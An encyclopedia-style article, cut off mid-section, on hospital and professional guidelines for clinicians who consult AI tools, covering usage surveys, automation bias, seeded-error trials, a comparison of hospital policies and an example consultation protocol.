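# Institutional guidelines and training for clinicians who consult AI tools

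## Clinicians, AI tools and automation bias

Institutional guidelines on AI consultation are a hospital, clinic or professional body's rules on which artificial intelligence (AI) tools its clinicians may consult, for which decisions, and how they must handle the answers. A clinician consults an AI tool by using its output to help decide on a patient's diagnosis or care. The rules have several purposes, including protecting patient privacy, providing legal protection, and preventing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. Training in the use of AI is also partly meant to prevent automation bias.

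Clinicians' habit of consulting AI tools is only a few years old. In 2026 the Miami Herald described an overnight shift at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, during the previous summer. A patient came in with puzzling symptoms, and within seconds two medical students and a resident (a doctor in specialist training) were consulting OpenEvidence, a free AI app for physicians. Their older colleague, Nicholas Gavin, soon learned that a third of the hospital's 9,000 doctors already used it regularly. Institutions are now catching up with written acceptable-use policies of the kind that *The Case for a Generative AI Acceptable Use Policy in Urgent Care* (Ayers, 2025) recommends.

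### The tools

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini are the most familiar AI tools. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in free prose. A doctor can type in a short history and ask what else might explain it, much as they might informally ask a colleague. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) contrasts some awkward properties of chatbot answers with those of older computer aids. The same question can bring different answers on different tries, and the way the doctor frames the case affects the answer. The prose sounds confident even when the model's internal certainty is low. The exchange is also private, so no colleague is there to express doubt.

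Medical question-answering tools, such as OpenEvidence, ClinicalKey AI and UpToDate Expert AI, pair a language model with a library of medical sources. Many use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database of journals and guidelines for relevant material, and the language model writes an answer from that material and what it learned in training. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence has agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *JAMA* journals, among others. Doctors tend to trust these tools more than general-purpose chatbots. In *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots* (Ruprecht, 2026), one professor says that ChatGPT "is like your crazy uncle". But Hunton and colleagues find neither group of tools superior overall, though the references that many medical tools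 supply make an answer easier to check.

Clinical decision support is software, often built into the patient record, that gives alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a particular patient. A typical example is a warning that someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Much of this software uses a statistical formula, not a language model, to turn vital signs and laboratory values into a number. Being built into the record doesn't guarantee that a tool works well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects diagnosis, cites a sepsis model in hospital use that scored 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Hospitals are now adding language models to the record too. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* cites a national survey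 in which 31.5% of US non-federal acute care hospitals had generative AI integrated with the record, and another 24.7% planned to within a year.

Image readers are programs that mark or grade findings on scans, X-rays or live video, such as a suspicious spot on a mammogram or a polyp during a colonoscopy. Like alerts in the patient's record, and unlike chatbots, they deliver their output whether or not the clinician asks for it.

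Using AI to draft a note differs from consulting it. An AI scribe listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and turns it into a note for the record. Its mistakes are mostly about what happened in the room, and the clinician, who was there, can check the draft against memory. A clinician who consults AI often does so because she does not know the answer, so memory is little help in checking it. Hunton and colleagues point out that the two uses are getting harder to distinguish, because some scribes now recommend tests and treatment steps based on the recorded conversation. A clinician who weighs such a recommendation is consulting AI, even if the product is labeled a scribe.

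### How many clinicians use them

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The headline figure of 81% is the share with "any awareness or use" of AI in their practice. About 72% named at least one use, and the other 9% were unsure which tools their practice offered. The association's earlier figures, 38% for 2023 and two in three for 2024, are still widely quoted but out of date. The 2024 figure also includes physicians who didn't name a use, and only 48% named one that year. The association changed its list of uses and its answer options between surveys, so the growth is real but its exact rate is unreliable.

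Only part of this use is consultation. The most common use, at 39%, was summarizing medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, while 17% used AI for assistive diagnosis. Much of the rest was paperwork: 30% used AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% for billing codes, charts or visit notes. Since a research summary may or may not concern a particular patient, the share of physicians who consult AI about their patients is probably between 17% and 72%. A survey by Doximity, a professional network that has its own medical chatbot, put current use of any kind at 63% in January 2026, up from 47% the previous April, according to TechTarget's *Survey*.

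Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports on 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and over that time these clinicians submitted 270 million queries. Clinical decision making, prominently treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of the queries, and diagnosis accounted for 13.9%. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, which is a sensible use of a reference tool, but those are also the fields where they are least equipped to notice a wrong answer.

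Smaller surveys show that the choice of tool depends on the setting. At one large US teaching hospital that had endorsed no AI system, Bagla and colleagues found that 36 of 54 hospitalists (clinicians who look after patients on the wards) used AI in their clinical work. Of these 36, 28 used OpenEvidence and four used ChatGPT. Thirty-one used AI to list possible diagnoses, though most used it less than a quarter of the time. *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology* (2026) reports that among British rheumatologists, 45% of 173 respondents used ChatGPT and 2% used AI-based decision support, while 39% of those who answered a question on frequency never used AI clinically. OpenEvidence markets itself only to professionals in the United States, which may explain some of the difference.

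### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a doctor who has recorded a patient's penicillin allergy might still prescribe penicillin on a chatbot's recommendation.

Automation bias produces two types of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) defines in the usual way. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice. For example, an AI image reader might mark a harmless widening at the root of a brain artery as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge, and the radiologist reports an aneurysm. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when the image reader leaves a cancer unmarked and the radiologist passes the mammogram as normal. Omission errors are harder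 to write a rule against because there is no answer on the screen to check.

Errors of commission and omission can overlap in practice. *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, a radiology trade article from AuntMinnie, equates commission with reading a normal mammogram as cancer and omission with reading a cancer as normal. These definitions work for a system that only flags suspicious spots. But when a system grades every image, a radiologist who copies a falsely reassuring grade both acts on wrong advice, which is commission, and misses a cancer, which the article counts as omission.

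Guidelines should aim for appropriate reliance, also called trust calibration: accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Clinicians cannot know in advance which advice is right, so much depends on whether the advice prompts them to look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) recorded why radiology residents revised their readings of mammograms after seeing AI output. In some cases, the AI had highlighted a finding that the resident had overlooked. A resident who rechecks the image, confirms the finding and changes the rating has relied on the AI appropriately. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI over their own first judgement, which is closer to automation bias.

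Clinicians can also err by rejecting good advice from an AI tool. Five radiology societies, in their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, call this algorithmic aversion and treat it as the opposite of automation bias. The trials that Sánchez reviews give an idea of what is lost when clinicians reject such advice. In a Swedish screening trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. In a colonoscopy trial, AI assistance raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Neither trial measured deaths, so the benefit in lives is unknown. A randomised trial with written cases hints at a similar loss with language models. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%,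 while the model alone scored 92%.

A guideline that only lowers clinicians' trust in an AI tool can do harm. Suppose a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a stern warning leads clinicians to reject one in ten of the suggestions they would otherwise have accepted, without making them better at telling good advice from bad. On average, they will turn down nine more right suggestions for every additional wrong one. If researchers counted only the wrong advice that clinicians avoided, the warning would look like a success.

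### The mammography experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how strongly wrong advice can sway radiologists. In its experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which runs from clearly benign to highly suspicious and helps doctors decide what happens next. The interface loaded each mammogram, appeared to evaluate it, and displayed its result with a heatmap.

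The AI system was simulated, and the researchers decided when its suggestions would be wrong. It suggested the correct category for all ten mammograms in the initial training set, which gave the readers good reason to trust its later suggestions. Of the remaining 40 mammograms, 12 (30%) had an incorrect suggested category.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
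|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had practiced for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. Lead author Thomas Dratsch said in the release that he had expected less experienced readers to follow wrong suggestions but was surprised that the experts did too. More experienced readers still showed less bias when the false suggestion was too high a category. The researchers' bias score in those cases averaged 4.0 among inexperienced readers, 2.4 among the moderately experienced and 1.2 among the very experienced.

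When shown a correct category, readers in every group still gave a different one about a fifth of the time (left-hand column of percentages). The same people showed both over-reliance and under-reliance on the same day.

These numbers may not apply directly in a clinic. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how these radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms alone. Five very experienced readers is a small group. A wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories can lead to similar care. Sánchez, who grades evidence by its strength, counts simulated reading experiments as a signal that calls for further testing. Still, a fall of 60 percentage points is very large, and these limits would not eliminate it.

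### How a seeded-error trial works

Most of the later evidence on automation bias comes from seeded errors, which are mistakes that researchers or teachers deliberately put into AI advice to see whether clinicians catch them. Waiting for natural errors would be slow, and letting a known error reach a real patient would be indefensible.

Researchers studying automation bias give clinicians cases whose correct answers are already known. Each case comes with AI advice, which is sound in some cases and wrong in others, and the clinicians aren't told which. In some trials, such as the one by Dratsch and colleagues, every participant receives both kinds of advice. In others, participants are randomly assigned to receive either sound or flawed advice. Many are vignette trials, in which clinicians read a written history, examination findings and test results instead of treating a patient, and researchers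 score their answers against a key. No patient can be harmed, but the clinicians also can't ask a patient further questions, and their answers don't affect anyone's care.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, counted a response as automation bias if the AI interpretation was wrong and the resident's BI-RADS category or management recommendation matched it. This rule would also count any mistakes residents would have made without the AI.

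*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids that problem by having nine readers rate 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On the scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it. They were already suspicious in more than a third of the readings without AI, so the false marks can account only for the 40-point drop. Very experienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" in 63.3% of readings in both conditions. This is hard to reconcile with the mammography result, but 30 readings per group in each condition are too few to overturn it. It is still unclear whether long experience protects against wrong advice. Training does not guarantee protection, since Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians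 who had studied AI literacy.

In the trials that follow, the error rate researchers choose affects how useful distrust appears. They plant many errors because a trial with two or three would need an enormous number of participants. When 12 of 40 suggestions are wrong, a clinician who rejects advice at random rejects seven right suggestions for every three wrong ones. With a tool that errs once in 50 cases, the same clinician rejects 49 right suggestions for each wrong one. Errors that rare may also be harder to catch, because each one comes after a long run of sound advice.

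## What hospital AI policies say

Most hospital AI policies have detailed rules for approving tools and protecting patient data, but very little guidance on what a clinician should do with an AI answer about a particular patient. Automation bias occurs when clinicians use these answers, after the tool has been approved.

### Three kinds of rule

Governance rules determine who approves, monitors and can withdraw an AI tool. They bind committees, managers and vendors. Acceptable-use rules determine which tools staff may use, for which tasks and with what data. Consultation protocols specify what triggers an AI consultation, who assesses the patient first, and what the clinician checks and records.

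All three kinds of rule could apply to a single sepsis alert. A governance rule might require the chief medical officer to approve any change to the score that triggers the alert. An acceptable-use rule might forbid nurses from pasting the patient's chart into a public chatbot to ask what the alert means. A consultation protocol might require the doctor who gets the alert to examine the patient and write down her own opinion before opening the details.

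Good governance reduces wrong answers because a committee can reject bad tools. Acceptable-use rules can keep clinicians from using AI for the riskiest tasks. But a doctor who uses an approved tool for an approved task, without breaching privacy, can still accept a wrong diagnosis from it, and only a consultation protocol addresses that risk.

The kind of rule a clause sets isn't always obvious. UW Medicine, the University of Washington's health system, has a policy on when a proposed use of AI requires internal review, which a clinician might mistake for advice on when to consult AI. "Human oversight" can mean either a committee that reviews a tool every quarter or a doctor who rereads an answer before acting on it.

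### Which tools, tasks and data

Acceptable-use rules are usually specific enough to apply to a particular case. Suppose a doctor uses her own ChatGPT account to ask what could be wrong with a 62-year-old woman who has a fever, low blood pressure and a penicillin allergy, leaving out the patient's name and date of birth. Whether this breaks a rule depends on where the doctor works.

*Generative AI Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), a two-page sample policy for urgent care clinics from the *Journal of Urgent Care Medicine*, prohibits staff from using AI to diagnose, prescribe or generate treatment plans. They may use it to draft health tips, simplify memos or summarize medical literature for their own continuing education. The policy covers only ad-hoc use of tools like ChatGPT, so the ban would not apply to a chatbot built into a clinic's record software.

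The question is also off limits under the *AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) from the Kansas Health Institute, a nonpartisan policy organisation. Hospitals create their own policies by completing the template's checkboxes and blanks. The template sorts tasks into three risk tiers and tools into three security levels. Clinical decision-making is in Tier A, the riskiest, and staff may do Tier A tasks only with Level 1 tools, which need a privacy contract, encryption and human approval of every output. A clinician's personal ChatGPT account is Level 3, even if it is paid. Leaving out the patient's name makes no difference, because the task is still clinical.

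The same doctor could ask ChatGPT to summarize a published sepsis guideline, which is a Tier C task. A question about which antibiotics suit pneumonia in people with a penicillin allergy is harder to classify, because it mentions no patient but is probably about one. KHI's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026), a guide to filling in the template, recommends choosing the higher tier when in doubt.

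*Clinical Faculty and Clinician Educators*, the guidance from Western Michigan University's medical school for practicing doctors who teach, allows only approved tools in clinical contexts. Clinicians who are exploring what AI can do may use de-identified information or invented cases, so a question that is allowed as an exercise could be forbidden as a consultation.

*Guidelines and Recommendations for the Use of Generative AI in Clinical Care* (2024), from the University of Kentucky's AI committee, UK ADVANCE, recommended against using generative AI outside the university's patient record software and other secure systems. The committee's revision, *2025 Guidelines and Recommendations for Generative AI in Clinical Care* (2025), "advises strongly against" it. Both versions extend the warning to de-identified patient information, which WMed accepts for exploration.

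Mount Sinai Health System's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) can be read in two ways. It lets employees use a public tool with their supervisor's permission if they enter no sensitive information, which seems to allow the doctor's question. But it also requires the AI Review Board's approval for tools used clinically in patient care, which seems to rule the question out. The approval clause follows a sentence about tools that use sensitive information, so it may not apply to an anonymous question. The policy had been in force for some months when a resident at the hospital used OpenEvidence during the overnight shift that the Miami Herald described. Unless the hospital had already approved the app, the resident needed a supervisor's permission first, even under the more permissive reading.

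Another difficulty is that the policy defines an AI tool as software that "can independently change its own analytical methods". Read literally, this definition excludes a sepsis formula with fixed weights, and arguably ChatGPT, since its underlying model doesn't change itself during use. But the policy elsewhere gives ChatGPT and risk prediction models as examples of AI, so the drafters presumably meant to include both.

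The governance rules are more thorough. Mount Sinai Health System approves a tool for one intended use at a time, so a chatbot that staff may use to summarize research isn't automatically approved for suggesting diagnoses. Reviewers must reassess a tool used in patient care at least quarterly for its first 24 months. KHI would require a hospital to collect four written approvals (clinical, technical, compliance and final) before acquiring a Tier A tool. Each staff member would need training and written authorization before using it. The hospital would also have to find out whether the vendor has tested the tool on rural patients and record the answer, even if it is no.

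### After the answer appears

All five institutions' documents require some checking of AI output, but the amount varies. Mount Sinai Health System asks users to review inputs and outputs carefully for errors, and says that "in some cases", which it doesn't specify, they must validate an output before relying on it. WMed holds clinicians responsible for "reviewing, verifying, and validating" any output before they use it, without explaining how the three differ. In 2024 UK ADVANCE asked for verification of "all output". The 2025 version omits "all", perhaps only because an editor shortened the sentence.

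Only JUCM's sample policy specifies what to check AI output against, namely authoritative sources such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or peer-reviewed journals. Because the policy also bans using AI for diagnosis and treatment planning, the check will mostly apply to leaflets and staff training.

None of the documents specifies whether the clinician should assess the patient before seeing the AI's answer. KHI's guide advises that a resident should be able to interpret a basic chest X-ray without AI before relying on radiology software. But this advice concerns only the order of training, so a resident who can do this may still look at the software's answer first on every X-ray.

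At KHI, the clinician's judgement governs when the clinician and the AI disagree about imaging or laboratory results. This rule is useful because it settles who has the authority, but the clinician may still be wrong. It also applies only when there is a disagreement. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, many radiologists chose the same wrong category as the simulated AI, so such a rule would not have applied to them.

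The recording rules are weak too. KHI offers a box that would require clinicians to document when and how AI informed a decision, but the guide doesn't include it among the minimum requirements. The template's sentence for the patient's chart describes the clinical decision as "made independently" by the attending physician and the AI output as one input among several, which is hard to reconcile. A doctor who examined the patient first and a doctor who copied the AI's answer could both paste in this sentence, so it would be little use to anyone investigating an error.

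KHI suggests letting clinicians override alerts without penalty and without recording a reason, while the chief medical officer reviews patterns of overrides. This is a good argument for not requiring a reason: if rejecting an alert means filling in a form and accepting it takes one click, tired people will accept. But a count of overrides doesn't show whether they were correct. A hospital where doctors reject 40% of alerts might have a bad tool or overly suspicious doctors.

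The table compares the documents. The last four columns are the parts of a consultation protocol.

| Document | Governance rules | Acceptable-use rules | When to consult | In what order | How to check | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Health System | Detailed | Yes | No | No | Review for errors; validate "in some cases" | Review and sign AI-drafted records |
| KHI | Detailed | Detailed | No | No | Review and validate; no method | How AI informed the decision (optional) |
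| UK ADVANCE, both versions | Brief | Yes | No | No | Verify accuracy and appropriateness; no method | No |
| WMed | Brief | Yes | No | No | Review, verify and validate; no method | Disclose AI's meaningful contributions |
| JUCM | Minimal | Detailed | Never for diagnosis or treatment plans | No | Compare with authoritative sources | AI use in education, policies and quality projects |

An institution marked "no" in the table may still have such a rule elsewhere. Mount Sinai's committees must write protocols for each approved tool, and some of those may include steps for individual cases. But the policy only requires the protocols to ensure compliance with laws, regulations and institutional standards, and a committee could do that without mentioning who looks at the patient first. WMed also lets departments add clinical requirements.

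### National guidance and certification

A hospital that wanted to fill the empty columns might turn to the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that develops health AI standards with hospitals, technology companies and patient advocates. In September 2025 they issued joint guidance, Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It has seven elements:

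1. AI policies and governance structures. Hospitals should have a formal oversight structure, led by someone with technical expertise, and keep the board informed.
2. Patient privacy and transparency. Hospitals should protect patient data and, when appropriate, notify patients when AI directly affects their care.
3. Data security and data use protections. These include encryption, access controls and contracts that limit what vendors may do with exported data.
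4. Ongoing quality monitoring. Hospitals should test tools regularly, and more often when a tool informs clinical decisions.
5. Voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety-related events. Hospitals should report problems confidentially to an independent organisation that can pass the lessons on.
6. Risk and bias assessment. Hospitals should find out whether a tool suits the patients they serve.
7. Education and training. Staff should have role-specific training on the tools they use, and hospitals should consider teaching AI literacy more widely.

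The introduction lists overreliance as a risk, but none of the seven elements includes a step for a clinician to take with a patient's case. Training comes closest, since it should cover the proper use of each tool. Quality monitoring could easily miss overreliance. If a hospital compares a tool's outputs with known answers, it will notice when the tool gets worse, but not when clinicians become less careful with it.

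Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe the guidance as non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. CHAI followed up with a set of playbooks, and a week later the Joint Commission opened a certification program, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. More than 100 healthcare organisations helped with the playbooks, which cover eight topics: organizational AI policy, structure, resources, lifecycle management, risk and impact assessment, data management, third parties, and education, training and feedback.

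In June 2026, Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) reported that the Joint Commission had launched a certification for responsible AI use. The certification is voluntary, and MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* notes that applicants don't need Joint Commission accreditation. Its standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the program doesn't evaluate AI products or appropriate use cases. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certification.

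The Joint Commission deliberately kept the standards loose. Its executives told Healthcare Dive that they had considered prescribing who should sit on a governance committee, but then thought of small hospitals where the chief operating officer may also handle maintenance. They wanted standards that a clinic in Oklahoma could meet and that would still apply as the technology changed.

This is a persuasive reason not to demand seven specialists on a committee, but a weaker one for leaving out case-level steps. A clinic with one doctor can't staff a review board, but that doctor can write down a diagnosis before opening a chatbot. Small hospitals may need such steps more, because fewer colleagues are around to notice a mistake. But these steps take time, and a doctor working alone has little of it.

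### "Review and verify" at three in the morning

The most common clause in these policies requires clinicians to review and verify AI output before they use it.

A resident is covering several wards at 3 a.m. when a nurse calls her to see a 67-year-old man who has suddenly become breathless three days after a hip replacement. His blood pressure is 88/50, his pulse is 124 and his temperature is 38.1°C. The resident types a summary into the hospital's approved AI tool. It suggests sepsis from a chest infection, recommends intravenous fluids and antibiotics, and links to a guideline. She opens the link and finds that the guideline does recommend both for sepsis.

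The resident could now reasonably claim to have reviewed and verified the output. But the guideline only shows how to treat sepsis, not whether this man has it. A blood clot in the lungs is a well-known risk after a hip replacement, and it can cause breathlessness, low blood pressure and sometimes a mild fever. Antibiotics would not treat a clot, and too much fluid could put more strain on his heart. She needed to check the AI's diagnosis as well as its reference, but the clause gave her no reason to do so.

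The clause is also unclear about timing. KHI's version requires clinicians to validate AI-assisted findings before they affect patient care. A scan for a clot might take an hour to arrange. If the resident took the clause literally, she would withhold the antibiotics until the scan ruled out a clot, and the delay could kill the patient if he has sepsis. A sensible doctor would start whatever treatment her own examination justified. A better clause would state this and require verification only for treatment that depends on the AI's answer.

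The resident's case also raises the question of whose verification counts. KHI's template makes a supervising physician fully accountable for trainees' AI-assisted work, but her supervisor is asleep at home, and she has no rule about when to wake him. The template also restricts Tier A tools to staff who can perform the underlying task independently. The resident qualifies if the task is assessing a breathless patient, but not if it is working out what is wrong with this one. Most people who consult a tool because they are unsure wouldn't qualify under the second reading either.

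Of the five, only KHI mentions night shifts, in an optional box that commits the hospital to consider off-hours staffing when it reviews how clinicians respond to alerts. That may eventually lead to better alert settings, but the resident's instructions are the same at night as during the day. WMed advises clinicians who are unsure whether a use of AI is appropriate to pause and consult leadership, and provides an email address. This is reasonable for someone planning a new use of AI, but the resident needs an answer within minutes.

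An auditor examining the chart a month later would find the same note and signature from the resident whether or not she had opened the link. The hospital therefore can't tell whether anyone follows the clause, and can't use it to discipline or retrain anyone until something has gone wrong.

Finally, the clause applies only when there is output to verify. If the resident had relied on the hospital's sepsis alert and it had not fired, she could have made an omission error without breaking any rule. Similarly, KHI's incident reporting for alerts covers harm from an alert and harm from a failure to act on one, but not harm from an alert that failed to fire. The template's general section on AI-related errors would probably cover that.

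### A clause that clinicians could follow

A hospital could replace "clinicians must review and verify AI output" with the following example protocol for patients who are getting worse. Each hospital would have to set its own time limits and contacts.

1. Examine the patient and call the emergency team whenever the usual criteria apply. Don't wait for an AI answer. Don't treat a reassuring answer, or the absence of an alert, as a reason not to call.
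2. Before opening the AI tool, write one line in the record with the likeliest diagnosis, the most dangerous alternative and the next action. If an alert has already appeared, write "alert seen first" and then the line.
3. Use an approved tool. Include the patient's age, recent operations, allergies, current medicines and latest vital signs in the question.
4. Start any treatment that your own assessment and the hospital's emergency guidelines support. Before acting on anything that the AI answer added or changed, check it in two ways. Find at least one examination finding, test result or record entry that would probably be different if the AI were wrong. For a drug, dose or procedure, also look at the hospital's own guideline.
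5. Call the senior doctor on duty if the AI answer conflicts with your line in step 2, if the check contradicts the AI answer, or if you can't finish the check within ten minutes. Don't stop or withhold treatment on the AI's advice alone.
6. By the end of the shift, record which tool you used, whether it changed your plan, what you checked and whom you called. "No change" is an acceptable entry.

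The resident would now write something like "chest infection with sepsis; clot in lungs; fluids, ECG, chest X-ray" before she typed her question. The AI's answer would agree with her first guess, so she would have no conflict to report, but she would still have to look for a finding that could count against it. A chest infection bad enough to cause sepsis usually shows on an X-ray. If his X-ray was clear and one calf was swollen, those findings would contradict the AI's answer, and she would call her senior about a clot. She might have thought of all this without a protocol, as many residents would, but the protocol is meant for nights when she is too tired or busy to do so.

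An auditor could also check whether she had followed it. Approved tools can log the time of each question, and the patient record can log the time of each entry. Every month, a reviewer could take 20 consultations from the tool's log and count how many had a written assessment before the question, how many named a specific check, and how many led to a call when step 5 required one. If a doctor used a personal app on their phone, the hospital would have no log, so the audit would also depend on the acceptable-use rules.

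The same 20 cases would give the hospital some idea of whether its clinicians rely on the tool appropriately. Once the final diagnosis was known, the reviewer could compare it with the doctor's first line, the AI's answer and what the doctor eventually did. The comparison would reveal when a doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong AI answer or ignored a correct AI answer. The protocol requires no explanation for rejecting advice, so it keeps the main benefit of KHI's rule on overrides. Twenty cases a month is too few to detect rare errors, but a year's worth might reveal a pattern.

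The protocol adds perhaps two or three minutes to an emergency, and doctors could turn the line in step 2 into boilerplate, as they could with KHI's sample sentence. Some might stop using the approved tool and use their phones instead. The protocol also depends on step 5 leading to a real person. KHI tells hospitals to name a specific role for staff to contact about suspect AI output, and suggests the charge nurse followed by the chief medical officer. That may suit a report about a faulty tool, but the resident needs a doctor who can help her decide between sepsis and a clot. A small rural hospital with no senior doctor on site at night would have to arrange for one at a larger hospital to take the call.

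Trials are needed to establish whether writing down a diagnosis first prevents errors, and a hospital could reasonably test the protocol on one ward before adopting it. It wouldn't need to wait for new national standards. Mount Sinai Health System's committees could add these steps to the protocol it already requires for each approved tool. A hospital that starts from KHI's template could write them into one of the spaces marked "Other". Another option is to add them as a separate clause in the American Medical Association's model policy, which organisations can download and modify, according to the AMA's *How to develop AI policies that work for your organization’s needs*.

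## Rules on when to consult AI

A "when" rule defines when a clinician must, may or must not consult an AI tool. The resident's protocol covered what she should do before and after asking the AI about her breathless patient, but not whether she should ask about him at all. Hospitals can base a "when" rule on a list of tasks, the risk of the decision, the clinician's doubt, or the relative accuracy of the clinician and the AI.

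### Tasks, risk and doubt

A list of permitted and forbidden tasks is the easiest rule to write and audit. UK ADVANCE's warning about tools outside the university's secure systems singles out five uses, including "clinical decisions without proper expert and human oversight". But a senior doctor could reasonably think that her own presence counts as oversight, and the item would then not restrict her.

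Lists also group tasks, and an AI tool may be better at some tasks in a group than at others. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model interpreted images from inside the bladder. The model scored 84.5% on identifying the anatomy but only 48.2% on the final diagnosis. A list that permitted AI for "reading bladder images" would allow it for both tasks.

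Rules based on risk start with the tasks where a mistake does the least harm. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta recommends automating low-risk administration first and adding clinical tasks only after testing and audit. That is sensible for an unproven tool, but knowing how bad a mistake would be doesn't tell a clinician whether consulting AI makes it more or less likely. Missing a blood clot in the lungs can be fatal, for example, so she has reason both to be careful with the AI's answer and to want a reminder about clots. Risk is probably a better guide to how thoroughly she should check an answer than to whether she should ask.

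A third option is to consult AI when in doubt. Raja-Elie Abdulnour was the most senior physician in a Boston intensive care unit when a test suggested that a patient on a ventilator had streptococcal pneumonia. The obvious next step was to switch to an antibiotic that targets streptococcus, but Abdulnour remembered that the patient had tested positive months earlier and wondered whether the test was detecting the old infection. False positives are rare, at 3% to 4% of patients, so he asked OpenEvidence, which answered that the result could be a false positive. According to WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025), he read the whole answer, looked at the references and kept the patient on the broader antibiotics. The patient recovered enough to come off the ventilator, and later tests supported the decision.

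Abdulnour had a specific question and knew enough to judge the answer. But a rule to consult AI when in doubt doesn't help a clinician who is confident and wrong. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 4-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose at a clinic in Nairobi. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer (who sees patients on her own, much like a nurse practitioner), thought he had a cold, so she would not have consulted a chatbot. The clinic's software, which checks her notes automatically, displayed a yellow box with a prompt to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

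### Relative accuracy and the four zones

AI advice may mislead clinicians who are better than the AI at a task. If the AI is better, they could simply follow it, and *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why a human should be involved at all, apart from legal and ethical reasons. The most interesting cases are those where clinicians and AI do better together than either does alone, which researchers call complementarity.

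Whether an AI tool is more accurate than a clinician depends on the clinician as well as the tool. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians at four levels of experience diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. Blood specialists did better than the others at first, but the differences between the groups disappeared after they all saw a language model's suggestions. A hospital could therefore have one rule for specialists and another for on-call generalists.

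In *NEJM AI* in 2026, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu proposed a framework based on the relative accuracy of clinician and AI and on how much their errors differ. Suppose each is right in 80 cases out of 100. If they get the same 20 cases wrong, neither can correct the other. If they get different cases wrong, at least one of them is right in every case, and the problem is working out which. The framework has four zones: human-dominant, AI-dominant, hybrid review and disagreement resolution.

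In the human-dominant zone, the clinician is clearly better and should decide. Treatment for metastatic prostate cancer may be an example. The bladder cancer review cites a study that compared ChatGPT-4o's recommendations with those of a hospital's cancer specialists. The model agreed fully with the specialists in 56.1% of cases. It did acceptably on standard cases, but in metastatic prostate cancer it misjudged how far the disease had spread or put treatments in the wrong order. Specialists can be wrong, so agreement with them is a rough measure of accuracy.

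Adjusting insulin doses may belong in the AI-dominant zone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. They reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. Gupta mentions UpDoc, an insulin-dosing system that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025, in which clinicians still choose the targets and limits.

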